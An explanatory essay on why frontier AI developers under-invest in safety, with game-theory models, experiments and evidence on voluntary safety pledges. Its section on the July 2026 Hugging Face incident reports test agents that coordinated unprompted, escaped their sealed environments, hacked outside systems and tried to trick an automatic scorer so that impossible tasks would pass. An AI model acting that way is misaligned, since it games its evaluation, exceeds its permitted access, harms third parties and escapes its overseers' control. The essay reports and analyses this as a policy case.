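# Why safe AI practice needs continuing coordination, and how to encourage it

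## What counts as safe AI practice, and who decides whether it is adopted?

Safe AI practice is what an AI developer does to prevent harm from its models. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require them to follow some safe practices. Beyond that, each company decides how long to test a model, how closely to monitor it and which outsiders may examine it, even though much of the harm from a bad choice would fall on people outside the company.

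Six activities cover most of what "safe AI practice" means. Four appear in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals to governments. The other two, monitoring and incident reporting, became urgent in 2026, when AI agents at several companies broke out of their test environments.

- Testing for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment. Testers try to find out whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it tends to pursue ends that its developers and users did not intend.
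- A safety framework, which is a developer's written policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. In all three, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a model that crosses a capability threshold must get stronger security and tighter controls on its deployment.
- Protection of model weights, the numbers that a training run produces. Whoever copies the weights has the model.
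- Monitoring of agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools. Monitoring systems scan the agents' actions and written reasoning and alert staff when something looks wrong.
- Incident reporting, which means telling the people affected, the authorities or the public when a model has done something it should not have.
- Outside review by an external evaluator, a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safe practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that such reviewers need access to non-public information, since many of the details that matter are confidential, often for good reason.

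### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, in sealed environments without internet access. Without any human telling them to, they found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given test tasks that were impossible to solve as set. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

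Hugging Face cleaned up after the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that the intruder had reached internal datasets and several credentials, and that company teams had responded around the clock. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Staff rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into OpenAI's own research systems. The damage could have been much worse. At Hugging Face, the agents opened only five datasets of customer content, IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief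 executive, Amodei (2026), grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable group of agents with the same inclinations.

OpenAI alone had decided on the safeguards. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the company had deliberately reduced them for the test. OpenAI already had systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and it chose to run them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight and has improved the system since the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well the July version would have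 done.

People inside OpenAI had also seen warnings. In late May a team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Other developers have had similar but less severe incidents. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more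 incidents across the major AI companies.

### What safe practice costs a developer

Testing and monitoring mostly use computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the Texas A&M economist Gan (2026), divides a frontier developer's chips among three uses: serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer. Chip time spent on safety earns no revenue and does not advance the next model. Developers cannot rely on idle chips for this work. Anthropic, for one, states that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded its supply. Gan assumes a developer that starts by giving safety research 5 percent of its computing power, a share not measured at any company. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, in Gan's model, taking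 extra computing power for safety from capability research harms customers less than taking it from customer service directly.

Another drawback of monitoring is that it will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A safety framework is easy to write, but it is harder to keep to when a finished model crosses a threshold and the release has to wait. This is why Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to ask whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Security work takes time too. After July, OpenAI cut research systems off from the internet, tightened access to model weights and paused part of its training. At the end of August, its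 largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

Outside review requires a company to share confidential information, and OpenAI limited how much it shared. Three investigators spent six days on its premises and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credit for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. It also set the questions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists the effectiveness of the safeguards and the planned repairs among the matters outside the agreement. The independent report therefore explains in detail how the agents behaved but leaves open whether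 OpenAI had protected others well enough. METR adds that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgment calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI still gave more access than was usual in the field. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

Reporting incidents can expose a company to legal action. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Fifteen states jointly demanded an account from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In November California sued, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After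 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified. These actions might lead other companies to publish less, although California's complaint also objects to nondisclosure, alleging that OpenAI had made 27 losses of control public while telling investigators of more than 80. No court has yet tested those claims.

### Who can influence the decision

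The developer decides whether to adopt a safe practice, but it depends on others for chips, money, staff and permission to operate. Each of them has some leverage over the developer.

| Party | Its lever |
|---|---|
| Developers | Dividing staff and computing power between safety and everything else |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Supplying or withholding computing power |
| Governments | Making a rule binding and punishing those who break it |
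| Insurers | Setting the price and conditions of cover |
| Customers | Choosing whose models to buy |
| Investors | Providing or refusing capital |
| Employees | Protesting together, with skills the company needs |
| Campaigners | Directing public attention |

The parties that can put pressure on a developer differ in what they can influence. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is much harder to tell safety research from capability research. A supplier is therefore better placed to limit how much computing a developer uses than to judge what the developer does with it. Insurers and customers could reward care only if they could recognise it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and that governments, as large customers, write audits into their purchasing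 rules. Both ideas need outside review, which developers now grant on their own terms. Only the developer holds the information that the other parties would need to use their influence well.

Employees are an exception, since they see the work from inside. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urges the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said they appealed to the government because competition is too intense for any one developer to slow down alone.

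### Externality, free riding and collective action

The simplest economic term for the difficulty those employees describe is an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on someone else. A household that burns damp wood saves on fuel while its neighbours breathe the smoke. Hugging Face's lost nights in July were a cost of this kind. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that any sound system of governance must make developers bear at least a meaningful share of such costs, including harm to people who are neither the developer nor its users.

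Free riding is benefiting from others' safety spending without paying a share of it. If the residents of a street pay for a flood wall, it also protects the neighbor who refused to contribute, so each resident has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Safety research creates the same incentive because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to other companies. Companies are therefore likely to spend too little on it, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Companies in an industry also share a reputation. Brundage and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as the kind of event that can set back a whole industry, including its safer companies. A careless developer can benefit from the trust that careful ones have earned, and the careful ones are also harmed when that trust is lost.

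In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. At a seated concert, for example, if the front row stands up to see better, the row behind has to stand to see at all, and soon the whole hall is standing, less comfortable and with the same view as before. Nobody gains by sitting down alone. Axios describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, the two-party version of this problem, because AI may be safer if every developer slows down, but one that slows down alone risks losing its market.

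The comparison has limits, because companies evidently do act alone sometimes, when the sacrifice is small enough or they have just had a scare. OpenAI paused training on its own after July, and Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, without waiting for its rivals. But he thinks developers have to agree together on limits to the rate of AI progress.

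### Four grades of rule

Who can hold a developer to its commitments matters more than what those commitments are. A company's own policy is the weakest kind of rule because the company can rewrite it. In February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause development that had been in its safety framework. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Nobody outside the company could veto the change.

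In a joint pledge, several developers make the same public promise. Examples are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and the Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that six US companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. A company that breaks such a pledge embarrasses itself in front of its rivals and the governments that hosted the signing, but it pays no fine.

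A self-regulatory body is an organisation, run or funded by an industry, that sets rules for its members and may inspect and punish them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create one, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would have authority only over companies that join and stay.

Laws also bind developers who would not adopt safe practices voluntarily. Anthropic keeps its voluntary safety policy, which can go beyond what the law requires, separate from its framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The California and New York laws currently require developers mainly to describe their safety practices and publish test results. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company argues that such transparency is no longer enough and that government should be able to block the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk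 of catastrophe.

The grades can overlap. California's suit against OpenAI, which relies in part on the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that the company's assurances about safety and security were deceptive. If the court agrees, developers could be held liable for such assurances even when no safety law required them to make any. They may then keep their promises more carefully or make fewer of them.

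## Why would a company left alone do too little?

In most industries, companies take care to make their products safe without having to promise anything, because unsafe products lose them money. Customers stop buying, courts award damages, and regulators can order the product off the market. Drug companies compete hard to be first, but they still run long trials. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) whether the same pressures would make AI companies careful enough. They thought each pressure was probably weaker in AI than in other industries, and that competition between developers would make companies even less careful.

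### Why markets, courts and regulators may fall short

A market rewards safety when buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Airline passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software, and customers have much the same difficulty judging a neural network. They could wait to see which models fail, but then somebody has to suffer the failures. The developer may not know either, and can honestly overrate the safety of its own model.

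Even a well-informed buyer thinks mostly of harm to itself, so the market does little to prevent harm to third parties. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts, who judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks but developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. They also ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards, an estimate based on opinion rather than accident records.

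Liability is supposed to make a company count the losses of outsiders, but it works only if a victim can show who caused the harm and the defendant can pay. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to one developer. Losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the developer and its insurer can pay, and a company has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Courts also award damages only after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

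Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. When Askell and colleagues wrote, hardly any laws were aimed at AI. Laws passed since then have weakened this part of the argument.

The paper deliberately describes a pessimistic case. It treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which its authors do not believe, and it assumes at least a moderate advantage to arriving first. That advantage may not exist, because latecomers can copy a pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets they do better than the pioneer. If a developer loses little by coming second, it has little reason to rush its testing.

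### A worked example with two firms

Suppose two firms sell similar AI models. Taking proper care costs each firm 10. Each firm that skips it adds 15 percentage points to the chance of an accident, so the chance is 30 percent if both do. An accident costs both firms 50 each in lost customers and public trust, and costs outsiders 500. The table shows each firm's expected loss, with Firm A's first.

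| | Firm B careful | Firm B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | 10, 10 | 17.5, 7.5 |
| **Firm A careless** | 7.5, 17.5 | 15, 15 |

Skipping care saves a firm 10 and costs it 7.5, which is 15 percent of 50, so the firm comes out 2.5 ahead whatever the other firm does. Both firms can work this out, so both skip it and lose 15 each, when they could have been careful and lost only 10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

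Outsiders lose far more, 75 on average for each careless firm. A firm deciding alone will pay up to 7.5 for care, because it counts only its own losses. If the two firms could make a binding agreement, each would pay up to 15, because each firm's care also saves the other 7.5. Counting outsiders' losses too, care is worth buying at any price up to 90. An agreement between the rivals would therefore secure care that costs 10. If care cost 40, both firms would prefer to go without it, and an agreement between them would not help the public.

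Liability can change a firm's choice. If a firm has to compensate enough victims that its own loss per accident rises from 50 to 80, carelessness costs it 12 and care becomes cheaper, again whatever the other firm does. In this example, any loss to the firm above about 67 is enough, although the accident does 600 of damage in all. But a firm with only 60 to lose would stay careless however much the court awarded, so the effect of liability depends on the details of the rules.

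### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues put the choice in a general form. A firm compares four outcomes: both firms are careful (*a*), it alone is careful (*b*), it alone is careless (*c*), or both are careless (*d*). If it thinks the other firm will be careful with probability *p*, care is its better choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Each of the five letters corresponds to one way to encourage a company to take more care. Most of the methods and examples below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper.

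| Factor | What has to change | Policy lever | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm thinks the other likelier to be careful (*p* rises) | Openness about safety spending, public commitments | Joint work on safety benchmarks |
| Shared upside | Care by everyone is worth more (*a* rises) | Early common standards, joint safety research | Events where fraud and compliance staff from different firms compare methods |
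| Low exposure | A careful firm loses less to a careless rival (*b* rises) | Making a standard a condition of entering the market | The EU rule requiring lead-free solder in electronics |
| Low advantage | A careless firm gains less (*c* falls) | Fines, or cheaper safety precautions | USB connectors: one that departs from the standard fits almost nothing |
| Shared downside | Carelessness by everyone costs more (*d* falls) | Showing how one failure would hurt the whole industry | The inspection body that US nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island |

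Many measures affect more than one factor. A fine for carelessness lowers both *c* and *d*, and a customer who pays extra for safety raises both *a* and *b*. Payoffs also affect trust, since a firm that knows its rival faces the same fine has more reason to expect that rival to be careful.

Trust alone doesn't make a firm careful in the two-firm example. The payoff from being careful is 2.5 lower than the payoff from skipping care, whether or not the rival is careful, so *p* doesn't affect the choice. But a single round is the worst case. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can respond to carelessness with carelessness, and that threat gives each a reason to be careful now. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two developers who can change speed at any moment.

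### The assurance game

One change to the example makes trust between the firms matter a great deal. Suppose the public buys more AI only when both firms are careful, and that the extra sales are worth 5 to each firm. Each firm now does best to be careful if its rival is careful, for a net loss of 5 instead of 7.5, but still does best to be careless if its rival is careless, losing 15 instead of 17.5.

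Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each go after a rabbit if they doubt the others. The outcome is stable whether both firms are careful or both are careless, because neither gains by switching alone. With these numbers, a firm chooses care if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If a credible outside review raised each firm's estimate of that chance from 40 to 60 percent, both would switch from carelessness to care.

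Punishment also works in a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues note that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma solves the stag hunt too, though not the reverse. But a firm that is careless only because it distrusts its rival doesn't want to cheat, so good evidence about the rival's conduct may be all it needs. Providing that evidence is likely to cost less than policing both firms.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the kind of game AI developers are playing depends on how likely they think disaster is. In its model, two parties can each build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, or hold off. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a party should expect to lose by building once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent. Above that point, each party prefers to hold off as long as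 the other does, and the hard part is verifying that the other has. For a developer that values winning as much as it fears disaster, the threshold is 50 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier writers who took a similar view of races between countries and called them a trust dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models choose in such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practice as a stag hunt.

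The stag hunt model fits best when a catastrophe would ruin the careless company along with everyone else. The attack on Hugging Face was different because much of the repair work fell on a company that had no part in the test. For failures like that, a developer's own losses can be too small to make care worthwhile, even if it trusts its rivals completely. So companies probably need penalties or rewards, as well as information, to keep up everyday practices such as monitoring internal tests.

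### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of developers cutting safety to win. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, is how much they mind a rival succeeding, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

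If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ at 0.5, a value at which skimping on safety can easily outweigh skill, the risk is 75 percent with two teams and 90 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team risk to 50 percent.

Surprisingly, the risks at full enmity in Armstrong's model rise to 83 and 92 percent when all teams can see one another's capabilities. The leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, so it gives up nearly all of it when it sees a rival close behind. Openness could still build trust, because firms in an assurance game need to know how careful their rivals are rather than how capable they are. Developers could in principle share their safety procedures and incident records while keeping their research progress private.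 They will not always be able to separate the two cleanly, since a report on a model's dangerous capabilities also describes its abilities.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed a single race with one winner, and their percentages follow entirely from the inputs. Later models let companies divide their resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms split a limited budget between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people) even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it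 may as well try to win. When few firms are racing, bigger budgets lower the risk in this model because there is more to spend on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how large this effect could be in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. They move faster when competing because each developer gets the whole benefit of its own speed, counts only its share of the added danger, and wants to reach the market first. In the paper's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent with racing and about 4 percent under the common rule. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so the model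 illustrates how large the gap could be but does not estimate it.

In both of these recent models, one company's restraint has some effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment by one firm can lead its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and the gain is much smaller than under a rule that binds everyone.

### An experiment with people

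People may not behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of paid online participants played rival technology companies. In every round each player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

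Players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a player's general taste for risk would affect the choice, but neither prediction held. The rival's last move did seem to matter. In one of their regressions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe.

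That finding is tentative. The researchers looked for it after their predictions had failed, and in the type of analysis they had registered beforehand, it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. Being ahead made players significantly safer in only one of the two fullest regressions, and only after a round in which both players had played Safe.

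Copying a rival's last move is roughly how people would play an assurance game, so the experiment gives some support to remedies based on trust. It is a poor guide to how much competition itself adds, because every participant had a rival. It also leaves out harm to outsiders, since players risked only their own winnings, which came to a few pounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with frontier language models and found that they used more extreme strategies than people do, which suggests AI players are not a good substitute for human ones in such studies.

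### Does safety sell?

Anthropic has argued that competition can also make the industry safer. In 2024 TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described Amodei's case that his company can compete in a way that starts a "race to the top", in which rivals have to match its safety to keep up. There is some evidence for this. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported in December 2025 that the company's focus on safety was helping it win large business customers. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and that California and New York later put the idea into law. The same post notes that the frameworks did not produce agreement on how risky particular models are.

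Customers mainly reward the kinds of safety that protect them. A bank choosing a model wants one that does not leak account records, give clients false advice or obey instructions a fraudster has hidden in an email. The bank can test for some of these problems before signing a contract, and it will notice failures afterwards. A developer that does well on these points can expect to be paid for it.

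The bank cannot see how well the developer guards its model weights, whether anyone monitors its training runs, or how securely it isolates its test environments. It can read the developer's safety framework but cannot check that staff follow it. No customer could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by comparing products. Even a bank that could see all this would have little reason to pay for these precautions, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Reporting incidents may cost a developer sales, because a company that reports honestly looks worse than one that keeps quiet.

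When buyers cannot check how safe a product is, a company can also sell the appearance of safety. OpenAI's 2019 article describes a hypothetical developer of drone software whose popular "interpretability" feature gives misleading explanations, meant to reassure more than to inform. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar charge against Anthropic. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Independent review would help buyers tell real safety from its appearance, and could lead them to reward some safety practices they cannot see now, but it would not make them care about harm to strangers.

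The race to the top has been least effective at getting companies to delay more capable models, which is the most expensive kind of restraint. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified dropping its commitment to pause mainly by pointing to a collective action problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

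## Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

Companies keep some of their voluntary promises. Since 2023, leading AI companies have made three major joint promises about safety to governments, in addition to their own policies. The large developers have mostly published the documents they promised. There is much less evidence that companies have kept their promises about security, and four leading developers have weakened their promises to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous.

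### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight safety promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories promised to have testers attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks, to protect model weights and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

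In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

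Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. Some of the 11 develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, where the average was 34 percent and eight scored zero.

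The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September about 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and those six scored highest. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent. Being a large frontier developer therefore probably explains the gap better than signing early does.

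### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight promises was about publishing reports. Companies have a good reason to say little about how they protect model weights, since details would help a thief. But most could say more than they do. Anthropic disclosed that it has a programme against insider threats, and at least one company met each of the three tests on weight security.

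Silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise is to reward people for reporting vulnerabilities. A reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company that runs one has good reason to advertise it. The eight companies that scored zero on this promise probably had no scheme, or had one that did not cover AI.

The scoring was generous in other places. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them passed automatically because they make no models that produce either. Every company got credit for joining an information-sharing forum, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, although Wang and colleagues could not confirm that members discuss risks there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

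The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies describe their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare the signatories' conduct with that of companies that did not sign, or with their own conduct before 2023. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* raised the same doubt after the 2024 election. FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the promises under President Trump, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

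### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The UK government later added further signatories to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to 20. The original signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easier to check than most of the White House promises, because a company either has a published framework or does not.

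Many missed the deadline. A press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), says the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not done everything they promised. More frameworks followed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

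Publishing a framework was the easier part of the promise. The Seoul text also commits companies, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the limits they set. Several companies that published frameworks have since moved away from that idea.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct than any single pledge. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

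| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Meta's overall grade had risen since the previous edition, in winter 2025, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. Mistral and Z.ai still had no safety framework, two years after promising one in Seoul.

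A company can get a low grade without breaking a promise. One indicator, for example, is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which none of the companies had promised to endorse. The experts decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. They relied mostly on public information, so a company could also lose marks for being secretive. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that several of the experts share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers can add their own safeguards.

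These objections matter less for the index's findings about specific promises, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy. The four companies had also reversed bans on military use of their models.

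### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's reversal drew the most attention because other companies had modelled their frameworks on its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

Anthropic did apply stronger safeguards when it first had to. In May 2025 it activated the third level of its scheme, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biology and chemistry. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the old one with pushing it to develop those filters and says the cost was reasonable. But that same month in 2025, it narrowed the third level's security standard, which no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model added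 little to the risk.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

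Two other problems had little to do with rivals. First, Anthropic found that the thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had been released before the results came in. Second, the strongest safeguards might be more than any company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

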